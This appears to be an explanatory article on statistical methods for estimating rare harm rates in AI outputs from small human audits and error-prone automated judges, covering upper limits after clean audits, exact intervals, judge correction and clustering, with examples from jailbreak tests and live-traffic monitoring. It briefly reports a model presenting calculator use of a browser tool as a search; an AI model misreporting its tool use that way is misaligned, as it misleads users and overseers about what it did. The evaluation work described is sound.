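# Estimating rare harm rates when a small human audit contains almost no positives

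## Rare harms, imperfect judges and small human audits

The harm rate of an AI system is the share of a defined set of its outputs that people, working from a written standard, call harmful. Evaluators want this number for sets too large for people to read, such as all the replies a chatbot gave in a month or all the responses a model gave to a collection of attack prompts. They therefore leave most of the labelling to a judge, an automated classifier or language model that marks each output harmful or harmless. Judges are cheap but make mistakes, so people also label a small sample of the same outputs, called the audit. Evaluators compare the human and judge labels on this sample to correct the judge's count. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes the task as estimating the average human label from a small set of outputs with both labels and a much larger set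 with only the judge's label.

A few hundred human labels are very useful when the harm rate is 20%. But if only one output in a thousand is harmful, that many labels will usually include no harmful outputs, leaving almost no basis for a correction. Rates that low still matter when a model answers many queries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model answering a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produces about one harmful output a day.

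### Where the problem comes up

Jailbreak tests, which use prompts written to get past a model's refusals, are one setting where a small human audit checks an automated judge. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) collected 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from each of 150 small models, about 9.6 million in total. WildGuard, an open moderation model, classified each response as a refusal or not, and two of the authors read 1,200 responses to check its labels.

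Attack success rates in such tests can already be low. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives pass rates of 95.7% to 98.1% in four categories of jailbreak, so OpenAI's language-model graders found disallowed content in roughly 2% to 4% of responses. In the same document, OpenAI warns that error rates on its separate set of deliberately hard prompts do not represent average production traffic, and it repeats the warning in its system card for GPT-5.5 Instant. Hard test sets measure how a model behaves under pressure, so the rate at which harm reaches ordinary users has to be estimated from live traffic, where it is much lower.

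In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 to measure the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to lying about the use of tools. A GPT-5 model labelled the last reply of each conversation. For GPT-5.4, the rate of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents the action as a search, was 35.2 per 100,000 turns, or about one turn in 2,800. Williams and colleagues describe such figures as the output of a fixed grading procedure that they validated but that may be imperfect. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) adds that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

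The best-known published rates below 0.2% come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly active users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent, and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI wrote guides to the signs of each condition, reviewed its definitions with outside experts, and used a detection system to flag matching conversations in real traffic. It gave no uncertainty intervals and called the results initial estimates that may change materially as the guides and measurement methods develop.

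These numbers measure users in distress, not harmful replies, which must be rarer still. If the model responded badly to one in ten messages with suicidal signs (an invented share, for scale only), the harm rate for that category would be 0.005% of all messages, or five in 100,000. OpenAI reported a relative drop of 65% to 80% in responses that fell short of its standard, but published no absolute rate for them in live traffic.

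Social media companies faced this problem earlier. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has people label a sample of content views to estimate the share that are of content that breaks its rules. For some violations, the reviewers find so few cases that Meta publishes only an upper limit, which it is confident the true rate does not exceed. This measurement doesn't rely on an automated judge for labels, so the difficulty comes only from how rare the violations are.

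### Terms and symbols

The human label for an output is $Y=1$ for "harmful" and $Y=0$ for "harmless". The judge's label is $J=1$ if it flags the output and $J=0$ if it does not. A positive is an audited output with $Y=1$.

| Term | Symbol | Meaning | As a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate, or prevalence | $\theta$ | share of all outputs that are harmful | $P(Y=1)$ |
| Sensitivity, or recall | $s$ | share of harmful outputs that the judge flags | $P(J=1 \mid Y=1)$ |
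| False positive rate | $f$ | share of harmless outputs that the judge flags | $P(J=1 \mid Y=0)$ |
| Raw rate | $q$ | share of all outputs that the judge flags | $P(J=1)$ |
| Precision | $\theta s/q$ | share of flagged outputs that are harmful | $P(Y=1 \mid J=1)$ |

Sensitivity and precision are easy to confuse because both have the number of correctly flagged outputs as the numerator. Sensitivity divides that number by the number of harmful outputs, while precision divides it by the number of flagged outputs. When harm is rare, the two can differ greatly.

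All of this assumes that the human labels are correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) state the assumption explicitly in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*: people agree, or they settle disagreements by a fixed protocol. In practice, raters often disagree and some responses remain ambiguous. Correcting the judge statistically does not fix a vague labelling standard. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time when rating whether replies in sensitive conversations were desirable. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 responses from jailbreak tests, and 108 still counted as ambiguous or partial after the raters had reconciled their differences.

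Those 240 responses also show why an evaluator needs to know each output's chance of selection for an audit. By design, the set over-represents responses on which automatic judges disagreed, so the share of harmful responses in it does not estimate how often the attacks succeed. A uniform random audit avoids this problem. An audit that favours some outputs can also avoid it if the evaluator knows each output's chance of selection and weights the labels to correct for it.

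A confidence interval is a range that a fixed rule computes from a sample. Its coverage is the share of repeated samples for which the range contains the true rate. Meta, for example, says that if it repeated its measurement 100 times with different samples, it would expect the true number to lie within its 95% range 95 times. If a rule's stated coverage is 95% but its actual coverage is 70%, its intervals will look reassuringly narrow, and the error can't be detected from a single interval because coverage is a property of the rule.

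### A population of one million outputs

The methods are easiest to compare on a single example. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 outputs are harmful, so that $\theta = 0.1\%$, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The judge then flags 900 of the harmful outputs and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
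| Unflagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

In practice the evaluator knows only the totals in the right-hand column, 10,890 and 989,110, because the judge labels every output. The audit has to estimate how each row splits into harmful and harmless outputs.

Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of a judge when harm is rare. This judge labels 98.99% of the outputs correctly, but a judge that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

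### The judge's raw rate

Flags come from two sources. A share $s$ of the harmful outputs gets a flag, and so does a share $f$ of the harmless ones. Hence

$$q = s\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta).$$

For the example population, this gives $0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999 = 0.0009 + 0.00999 = 0.01089$. The raw rate is 1.089%, about eleven times the true harm rate. Precision is $0.0009 / 0.01089$, or 8.3%, so about eleven of every twelve outputs the judge flags are harmless.

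False positives cause nearly all of the error in the raw rate. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), who run a daily measurement of this kind at Pinterest, show this in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* by rearranging the formula. The relative error of the raw rate is about $f/\theta - (1 - s + f)$. In the example population, the first term is 10 and the second is 0.11. Perfect sensitivity would make the raw rate slightly worse, at 1.099%. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.1%, would lower the raw rate to 0.19%, which is still almost double the true rate. Dobi and colleagues also note that at a true rate of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the measured positives false, so they tune their labelling prompts mainly to reduce false positives.

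Missed harms lower the judge's raw rate and false positives raise it. Lee and colleagues derive the true rate at which the two errors cancel, $\theta = f/(f + 1 - s)$, which is $0.01/0.11$, or 9.1%, for the example judge. When the true rate is higher than this, the raw rate is too low. Rare harms all have true rates far below it, so the raw rate overstates them.

The raw rate also barely changes with the harm rate. The example judge would flag 1.000% of outputs if none were harmful and 1.178% if harm doubled to 0.2%, a difference of 0.178 percentage points. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the relation between the two rates to convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the judge's rate. For the example judge, a limit of 0.2% becomes 1.178%. If the judge's false positive rate drifted from 1% to 1.1%, perhaps after an update, the raw rate would rise to 1.189% with no change in harm.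 Dobi and colleagues treat sudden rises in their own series as suspect until they have checked them, because labelling errors tend to push a low rate upwards.

More outputs do not help. If the million outputs were a random sample from a longer stream, the usual 95% interval around the raw rate would run from about 1.07% to 1.11%. That interval is an excellent estimate of the share of outputs flagged, but it would almost never contain the true harm rate.

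Published figures for very rare behaviour depend heavily on the judge's false positive rate. A grader with a false positive rate of 0.035% would flag about 35 turns per 100,000 as calculator hacking even if the traffic contained none. This error affects the absolute rates more than it affects Williams and colleagues' comparison of forecasts with later rates, because the same graders produced both numbers in the comparison and much of their error is shared.

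Judge errors matter even more when each request is sampled many times. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 responses to each of 313 plainly harmful requests and counted the requests for which an automated judge scored at least one response as harmful. The share was 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, compared with 0.3% when the model gave one response per request. If a judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless responses at random, about 63% of the requests would be counted even for a model that never produced a harmful response. The Olmo result suggests that their judge's false-positive rate on this model's refusals is lower than that. Human readers would still need to check the flagged responses to determine how much of the 17.9% is real harm.

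### What a random audit of 1,000 contains

If we knew $s$ and $f$ exactly, we could use simple algebra to calculate the harm rate from the raw rate. We do not, and we cannot estimate them from the judge's labels alone because a correct flag looks the same as a mistaken one, so people have to read outputs to check the labels.

Suppose that people read 1,000 of the million outputs, drawn at random. On average, the audit contains one harmful output (0.9 flagged and 0.1 unflagged) and 999 harmless ones (10 flagged and 989 unflagged). The chance of finding no harmful outputs is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%. The chance of finding exactly one is also 37%, of two 18%, and of three or more 8%. The share of harmful outputs in the audit is an unbiased estimate of the harm rate, but it can only be a multiple of 0.1%, and more than a third of the time it is zero even though the population contains 1,000 harmful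 outputs.

Sensitivity is harder to estimate. *Noisy but Valid* estimates it as the number of flagged positives divided by the number of positives. With no positives, this fraction is undefined. With one, it is either 0% or 100%, so it can't equal the true value of 90%. The false positive rate is easier to estimate because the audit contains about 999 harmless outputs. Nine audits in ten contain no harmful output that the judge failed to flag.

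An audit of this size is small for the rate in question, though not by current practice (Chang and colleagues labelled 1,200 responses for their 9.6 million). Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, calculated that with 100,000 sampled conversations, graded by a language model, a behaviour needs a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. With 1,000 outputs and human readers, the required rate is about 0.3%, three times the rate in the example population.

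### Bias and scarcity

The judge's bias and the shortage of positives call for different remedies. The bias comes from the judge's error rates and stays the same however many outputs the judge labels. Knowing $s$ and $f$ accurately would remove it. The shortage comes from the harm rate and the size of the audit, and it would remain even if the evaluator relied on people alone, as Meta's upper limits show. A larger audit helps only slowly, because people must read 10,000 outputs to expect ten positives.

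A judge can help human auditors find more positives by directing them to the outputs most likely to be harmful. In the example population, one flagged output in twelve is harmful, compared with one in a thousand overall and about one in 9,900 among the unflagged. But the judge misses 100 harmful outputs, which it labels the same way as 989,010 harmless ones, and correcting the bias requires an estimate of how many harmful outputs it misses.

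## What a random human audit can show when it finds little or no harm

The simplest way to measure a harm rate is to draw $n$ outputs at random and have people read them all, without using the judge. The judge's errors then can't affect the estimate. If we assume for now that the readers make no mistakes, the only uncertainty comes from which outputs happen to be drawn.

### The upper limit after a clean audit

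An output drawn at random is harmless with probability $1-\theta$, so the chance that all $n$ are harmless is

$$P(\text{no positives}) = (1-\theta)^n.$$

In an audit of 1,000 outputs, the chance of a clean audit, meaning one with no positives, falls from 37% at the example rate of 0.1% to 13.5% at 0.2%, 5.0% at 0.3% and 0.7% at 0.5%. A clean audit would therefore be unremarkable at 0.1% and very surprising at 0.5%. An audit never draws the same output twice, but this barely changes the figures when people read 1,000 outputs out of a million.

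The upper limit turns this surprise into a number. After a clean audit, the evaluator rejects every harm rate that would give such a result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives, $u$, solves $(1-u)^n = 0.05$, which gives

$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For $n = 1{,}000$, the upper limit is 0.30%, or about 3,000 harmful outputs in the million. The example population has 1,000 harmful outputs, so the limit is valid but about three times the true number. A clean audit of the same size would give the same limit for a population with no harmful outputs.

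We can approximate $u$ without a calculator. Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-u) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $u$ is small, $\ln(1-u)$ is close to $-u$, so $u \approx 3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero, for samples of more than 30.

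As with any confidence interval, the 95% describes the procedure, not the probability that the harm rate is under 0.30%. That probability also depends on what the evaluator believed before the audit. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* notes that priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions when a sample contains no events. If an audit of 1,000 finds no harm, a uniform prior puts 95% of the probability below 0.30%, while the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%, puts 95% below 0.19%. The article recommends basing the prior on real knowledge, such as earlier measurements of a similar system.

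It also warns that people who use the upper limit in later calculations to be cautious may make worse decisions. One reason, according to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, is that the pessimism compounds when limits are combined. Suppose people check the same 1,000 outputs for 20 kinds of harm and find none. Adding up the 20 limits of 0.30% suggests that as many as 6% of outputs could be harmful in at least one of these ways. But none of the 1,000 outputs had any of these harms, so the limit for all 20 kinds together is also 0.30%. Comparing models by their limits can mislead too. A model with 3,000 clean outputs gets a limit of 0.10% and a model with 1,000 gets 0.30%, but the gap reflects only how many outputs people checked.

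### Clean sheets in red-team tests

Developers often report that a model produced no harmful output on a set of attack prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls the chance that a model with a given harm rate would pass such a test the false-certification probability. It equals $(1-\theta)^n$, where $\theta$ is the harm rate and $n$ is the number of prompts. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% has a 73.1% chance of passing StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, and a 59.4% chance of passing AdvBench, which has 520. Even on the largest of the eight suites Kaur examined, with 2,100 prompts, it has a 12.2% chance of passing.

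Solving the same formula for $n$ shows that keeping this chance below 5% takes 299 prompts if the true rate is 1% and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. Seven of the eight suites have at least 299 prompts, but none has as many as 2,995. Kaur concludes that these suites can support claims about fairly common harms but not about rare ones, which seems right.

The 73.1% is the chance that a model with a 0.1% harm rate passes, not the chance that a model that has passed has a 0.1% harm rate. In the 1,000-output audit, a clean result has a probability of 36.8% if the harm rate is 0.1% and 60.6% if it is 0.05%. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds of the higher rate relative to the lower one by 0.61. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would give the higher one a probability of 38% after a clean result, or 55% after exactly one positive, so neither result distinguishes well between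 them. Kaur calculates that it takes 4,602 clean prompts to shift the odds between these two rates by a factor of ten.

Kaur's figures depend on assumed harm rates and treat prompts as independent. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's safe prompts test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Finding no harmful responses to attack prompts does not limit how high the harm rate in live traffic could be, unless the evaluator can say how the two sets of prompts are related.

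### One or two positives

When the audit does contain positives, the same reasoning gives both an upper and a lower limit. The upper limit is the harm rate at which the audit would have a 2.5% chance of containing that many positives or fewer. The lower limit is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of containing that many or more. The range between them is the Clopper–Pearson interval, also called the exact interval because it uses the binomial distribution directly rather than an approximation.

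One positive in 1,000 gives an interval from about 0.003% to 0.56%, and the upper end is some 220 times the lower one. With no positives, the lower end is zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports this outcome in a language model experiment where none of the sampled responses was harmful and the method could give only the trivial lower limit. With no positives in 1,000, the upper end is 0.37% for a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% in each tail, and 0.30% for a one-sided limit, which leaves 5% in one tail. Auditors should state which they use.

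The interval in most textbooks is simpler. It takes the observed share $\hat\theta$ and adds and subtracts a multiple of its standard error:

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{n}}.$$

This is the normal, or Wald, interval. If the audit has no positives, then $\hat\theta = 0$, the square root is zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%. Read literally, it claims certainty that the system is harmless. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out this failure in language-model evaluations, along with the opposite nuisance of intervals that extend below zero. Both occur in the example population:

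| Positives in 1,000 | Chance of this count | Normal 95% interval | Clopper–Pearson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.37% |
| 1 | 37% | −0.10% to 0.30% | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 2 | 18% | −0.08% to 0.48% | 0.02% to 0.72% |
| 3 | 6% | −0.04% to 0.64% | 0.06% to 0.87% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 0.01% to 0.79% | 0.11% to 1.02% |

The normal interval misses the true rate of 0.1% whenever the audit is clean, so its coverage is only 63% instead of 95%. The exact interval misses only when the audit contains four or more positives, so it has 98% coverage. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (McGrath and Burke, 2021) reports 45.2% coverage for the normal interval with about 600 labels at the same rate, which is almost exactly the chance that 600 outputs include at least one positive.

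Bowyer and colleagues found a smaller shortfall in their own simulations, where nominal 95% intervals on 100 questions contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. But they drew the true rates evenly from 0% to 100%, so very few of their simulated models had a rate near 0.1%.

Some statisticians consider the Clopper–Pearson interval too wide and prefer the Wilson interval, which is centred on an estimate pulled slightly towards 50%. For rare harm, the choice has little effect on the upper limit, which under Wilson is 0.38% for an audit with no positives and 0.56% for one positive. But with three positives, Wilson's lower limit is just above the true rate of 0.1%, so the interval's coverage in the example is 92%. For a claim that a system is safe, Clopper–Pearson's guaranteed coverage is probably worth the small extra width.

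### About 100 positives for an error of 20%

An interval from 0.003% to 0.56% tells the evaluator roughly how bad things could be, but it can't show whether harm doubled since last month. That takes an estimate whose error is small compared with the rate itself. The standard error of the observed share is $\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/n}$. Dividing by $\theta$, and dropping $1-\theta$ because it is almost 1, gives

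$$\text{relative standard error} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\theta}}.$$

$n\theta$ is the expected number of positives, so relative precision depends almost entirely on how many harmful outputs people find. With 100 positives, the relative standard error is 10% and the 95% margin is about ±20% of the estimate. Halving the margin takes four times as many positives.

In *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, which describes how YouTube measures videos that break its rules, Liu (2019) says that keeping the relative error to 20% or less takes roughly 100 positive labels. At a harm rate of 0.1%, finding that many means reading about 100,000 outputs. If exactly 100 of those were positive, the exact interval would run from 0.081% to 0.122%.

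McGrath and Burke argue that evaluators should always state the margin of error relative to the rate. A margin of 0.05 percentage points is precise for a harm rate of 10%, but at a rate of 0.1% it is half the quantity being measured. They recommend relative margins between 10% and 50% and treat anything above 100% as unacceptable. In the example population, a relative margin of ±50% would take about 15,000 labels, while the audit of 1,000 has a nominal margin of ±196%. For ±40% at this rate, they calculate that the exact interval requires 34,000 labels, compared with 24,000 for the normal interval.

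Few organisations can afford this for every kind of harm. Liu says that for the policies violated less often on YouTube, most uniform samples of videos contained no violations, so the company used a classifier's scores to choose which videos people would review. Meta also samples more heavily where it expects violations. It publishes upper limits for the rarest violations, and gives the example of 0.04% for terrorist propaganda, which means no more than four views in every 10,000.

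Meta cautions that such a limit may move by a few hundredths of a percentage point between reports without any real change. For example, finding no violations in a simple random sample of about 7,500 views gives a limit of 0.04%. Finding one violating view in the next sample of that size would raise the limit to 0.063%.

### Mistakes by the human readers

People mislabel outputs too, and when harm is rare, their false alarms can greatly inflate the estimated harm rate, just as the judge's can. Suppose readers recognise every harmful output but also call 0.5% of harmless ones harmful. An audit of 1,000 outputs from the example population would then contain, on average, one true positive and five false positives. The apparent harm rate would be 0.6%, six times the true rate.

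Reading more outputs would narrow the margin of error but would not correct the estimate. An audit of 100,000 outputs would record about 600 positives, giving a margin of ±8% around a rate six times too high. Liu notes that reviewers' mistakes carry over into the measured rate, but then assumes that reviewers are always right. Even careful reviewers make enough mistakes to badly distort the estimate when the true rate is 0.1%.

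To reduce false positives, a second person can re-read every output that the first reader called harmful, and an output counts as a positive only if both agree. This takes only about six extra readings because the first reader flags so few outputs. If the two readers make mistakes independently, the expected number of false positives drops from five to 0.025. The second reader should not know what the first one decided, so it helps to mix in some outputs that the first reader called harmless.

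The weakest assumption is that the two readers make errors independently. If the false alarms are mostly borderline outputs that the labelling standard does not settle, like the ambiguous responses in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, the second reader will tend to label them harmful too.

Harmful outputs that readers overlook cause a smaller error, but re-checking positives does not recover them. If readers catch 80% of harmful outputs, a clean audit of 1,000 limits the rate of *recognised* harm to 0.30%. Dividing by 0.8 gives a limit of 0.37% on the true rate. Requiring two independent readers to agree lowers the share they catch to 64% and raises the limit to 0.47%.

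Meta's arrangement reduces both missed harms and false alarms. Two people may review the same sample, and a third breaks ties. With three independent readers of the quality described here, a majority would catch about 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flag fewer than one harmless output in 10,000. But two people must read every output, so the same budget covers about half as many. When false alarms are the main worry, it is better to use readers' time to re-check the positives.

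An audit that records no positives is some evidence that the readers raise few false alarms. If they mislabelled 0.5% of harmless outputs as harmful, only about one audit in 400 would record none.

### Outputs that share a prompt or a user

The formulas so far treat each audited output as a separate draw. But harmful outputs often come in groups, because one prompt produces many of them or one user keeps asking for the same thing. Whether this matters depends on how the evaluator samples the outputs and what the result is meant to describe.

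Suppose people read 1,000 outputs drawn individually at random from the million to estimate the harm rate of that million. The exact confidence limits hold even if a few users produced most of the harmful outputs. For example, if one user produced 500 of the million's 1,000 harmful outputs, each draw would still have a 0.1% chance of being harmful. But the limits apply only to those million outputs. If that user leaves, next month's rate could be half as high, and no interval computed from this audit allows for that.

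Grouping matters when the evaluator draws whole groups, for example by reading every reply in a sampled conversation or taking ten responses to each prompt. In the extreme case, a model's responses to any given prompt are either all harmful or all harmless. An audit of 100 random prompts with ten responses each then contains 1,000 labels but only 100 independent observations. If the audit finds no harm, the upper limit on the harm rate is 3.0%, ten times the figure that the formula gives for 1,000 separate draws.

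Most cases are milder. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of outputs per group and $\rho$, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in labels that lies between groups. Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives an effective sample size. Kaur's example has ten outputs per group and $\rho = 0.1$, for a design effect of 1.9, so 1,000 labels are worth about 526. The rule of three then suggests a limit of 0.57% after a clean audit.

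Kaur advises against computing an exact interval as if the effective sample size were the actual one, and recommends a model in which the harm rate varies from group to group. The usual choice, the beta-binomial model, gives a limit of 0.43% in this example. The shortcut's limit was too high here, though both limits are well above 0.30%.

The best recent measurements of this effect come from tests of ability. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew sets of 100 mathematics problems from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates variants of questions from templates. A model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. Ordinary 95% intervals were the same width in both cases, so with ten templates their coverage fell to 51%.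 Differences between templates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in success. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks drawn from software projects, differences between projects accounted for only about 3%.

So $\rho$ can be anywhere from negligible to dominant, and we cannot infer its value for rare harms from results on success at mathematics. Qiu estimates $\rho$ from earlier data and widens the intervals accordingly, which brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% for average success on single attempts.

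A clean audit can't be used to estimate $\rho$. If every label is "harmless", the labels don't vary within or between groups. The clustered standard error, a common correction, is also zero when there are no positives, and Bowyer and colleagues find it unreliable in small samples. The evaluator has to take $\rho$ from a similar system or an earlier audit with more positives, or else count only one output per group, which is safe but wasteful.

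When $\rho$ is high, sampling more responses to the same prompts is a poor substitute for sampling more prompts. It is also a slow way to learn about any one prompt. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) considers a prompt that draws an unsafe response once in a million tries. In its example, a budget of ten tries per prompt gives a one in 100,000 chance of seeing an unsafe response.

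Reports also need to state what they counted. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which describes a test with 328 prompts and five sampled responses to each. On four prompts, the model gave at least one response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The exact 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but the card does not give the number of harmful ones among the 1,640 sampled, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response.

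## Correcting the judge's count with its estimated error rates

An evaluator who knows how often the judge errs can work backwards from the judge's count to the harm rate. The raw-rate formula has one unknown left once $s$ and $f$ are fixed:

$$q = s\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta) = f + (s-f)\,\theta.$$

Subtracting $f$ and dividing by $s-f$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. The numerator removes the flags the judge would raise even if no outputs were harmful. The denominator rescales the rest, because the raw rate rises only from $f$ to $s$ as the harm rate goes from 0% to 100%. The formula works only if the judge flags harmful outputs more often than harmless ones, so that $s-f$ is positive.

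With the true error rates, the example population gives $(1.089\% - 1\%)/(90\% - 1\%)$, or exactly 0.1%. If the evaluator instead believes the false positive rate is 0.8%, the same raw rate gives 0.32%, about three times the true rate. If the evaluator believes it is 1.1%, the estimate is −0.01%, which cannot be a harm rate.

Errors in sensitivity matter much less. Assuming 80% instead of 90% gives an estimated harm rate of 0.11%, and even assuming 50% gives only 0.18%. An error in $s$ changes the estimate proportionally, but an error in $f$ shifts it by almost the same number of percentage points, so even a small one can be large relative to a harm rate of only 0.1%.

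The corrected estimate depends on the gap between $q$ and $f$, which is 0.089 percentage points here. The formula is useful only if the evaluator knows $f$ to well within that gap.

### The labels needed to know the error rates

The 95% margin on a false positive rate $f$ estimated from $m_0$ harmless outputs is $1.96\sqrt{f(1-f)/m_0}$. To reduce this margin to 0.05 percentage points when $f$ is 1%, people would have to read about 152,000 harmless outputs. The margin on the harm rate would still be about ±0.056 points, more than half the harm rate itself.

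Correcting the judge's count is also a poor use of 152,000 human readings. A random sample of that size would contain about 152 harmful outputs, and counting them would estimate the harm rate to within ±0.016 percentage points, which is better than the estimate that uses the judge's labels.

Sensitivity is hard to estimate because positives are scarce. If an audit contains only one positive, the exact 95% interval for sensitivity is 2.5% to 100% if the judge flagged it and 0% to 97.5% if the judge missed it. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within ten points takes about 35 positives, and finding that many by random sampling means reading 35,000 outputs.

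In an audit of 1,000, one more or one fewer false alarm changes the estimated false positive rate by 0.1 percentage points and the estimated harm rate by 0.11. Even if sensitivity were known to be exactly 90%, about 42% of audits would give a negative estimated harm rate. Replacing the negative estimates with zero raises the average over repeated audits to about 0.2%, twice the true rate.

### Intervals around the corrected rate

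Lee and colleagues give an interval that allows for uncertainty in both error rates. It starts from an approximate variance for the corrected rate:

$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{N} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right],$$

where $N$ is the number of outputs the judge labels, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of harmless and harmful outputs that people label. For the example audit, with $m_0 = 999$ and $m_1 = 1$, the standard error is 0.35 percentage points. Counting the positives in the same audit and ignoring the judge has a standard error of 0.10 points.

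The middle term, the uncertainty in the false positive rate, accounts for about 99% of the variance. The last term, the uncertainty in sensitivity, is small because $\theta^2$ multiplies it. So even if the evaluator could add a hundred known harmful outputs to measure sensitivity, the 95% margin would stay at about ±0.69 points.

Before applying the formula, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary flagged output and one imaginary unflagged output to each of the two groups that people labelled, a standard device for small samples. They make a similar adjustment to the raw rate, shift the centre of the interval slightly, and cut off anything below 0% or above 100%. Suppose the example audit contains one positive, which the judge flagged. The result then depends on how many of the 999 harmless outputs the judge also flagged:

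| Harmless outputs flagged | Estimated false positive rate | Corrected harm rate | Lee and colleagues' 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50% | 0.59% | 0.22% to 2.09% |
| 8 | 0.80% | 0.29% | 0% to 1.36% |
| 10 | 1.00% | 0.09% | 0% to 0.95% |
| 11 | 1.10% | −0.01% | 0% to 0.77% |
| 16 | 1.60% | −0.52% | 0% to 0% |

In the last row, the whole interval lies below zero, so cutting it off at zero leaves a single point. This would mean there is no harm, even though the audit found a harmful output. The intervals in the first and last rows both miss the true rate of 0.1%. About one audit in 15 has five or fewer false alarms, and about one in 21 has sixteen or more, so the coverage for this kind of audit is about 89%.

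The interval's coverage is not terrible, but its width is a bigger problem. In the typical case, with ten false alarms, the upper end is 0.95%, compared with 0.56% for the exact interval from the human labels alone. If the audit contains no positives, the formula estimates sensitivity from the two imaginary outputs alone, which sets it to 50% without any evidence. With ten false alarms, the upper end then rises to 1.28%, compared with 0.37% for the human labels alone.

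Lee and colleagues tested the interval under much easier conditions. Their simulated judge had 90% sensitivity and a 30% false positive rate, and they varied the true rate from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points. Each run had 1,000 judged items and 200 human labels. Half of those labels were positives, whereas at a harm rate of 0.1%, most random audits of 200 outputs would contain none. Coverage stayed close to 95% over 10,000 runs at each setting. They also tested the interval on real data by estimating how often people preferred one chatbot's answer to another's. The intervals covered the human result in 95% to 99% of random splits, but those win rates are far from zero.

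They also work out when a corrected judge beats human labels alone. With unlimited judge labels and a large audit, the condition is roughly

$$\frac{(1-\theta)\,f(1-f) + \theta\,s(1-s)}{(s-f)^2} \le \theta(1-\theta).$$

For the example judge, the left side is about 12.6 times the right. At 90% sensitivity, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.07% before the judge helped. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues assessed on the Chatbot Arena data met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark. Their rule for dividing human labels between positives and negatives is also a problem when harm is rare, because it uses the raw rate in place of the true rate.

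### Error rates of real harm judges

Published false positive rates for judges in jailbreak tests are well above 0.07%. The AI Security Leaderboard (2026) compared its judge with human labels on 400 examples. The judge flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses and missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, reports a false positive rate of 37.9% and a miss rate of 16.4% for its Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0.

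The table shows what each judge would report for a model that never produced a harmful response, and for one with a harm rate of 0.1%, if these error rates held. The last column gives how many harmless responses people would have to label to know the false positive rate to within 0.05 percentage points.

| Judge | False positive rate | Harm missed | Raw rate, no harm | Raw rate, 0.1% harm | Harmless labels needed |
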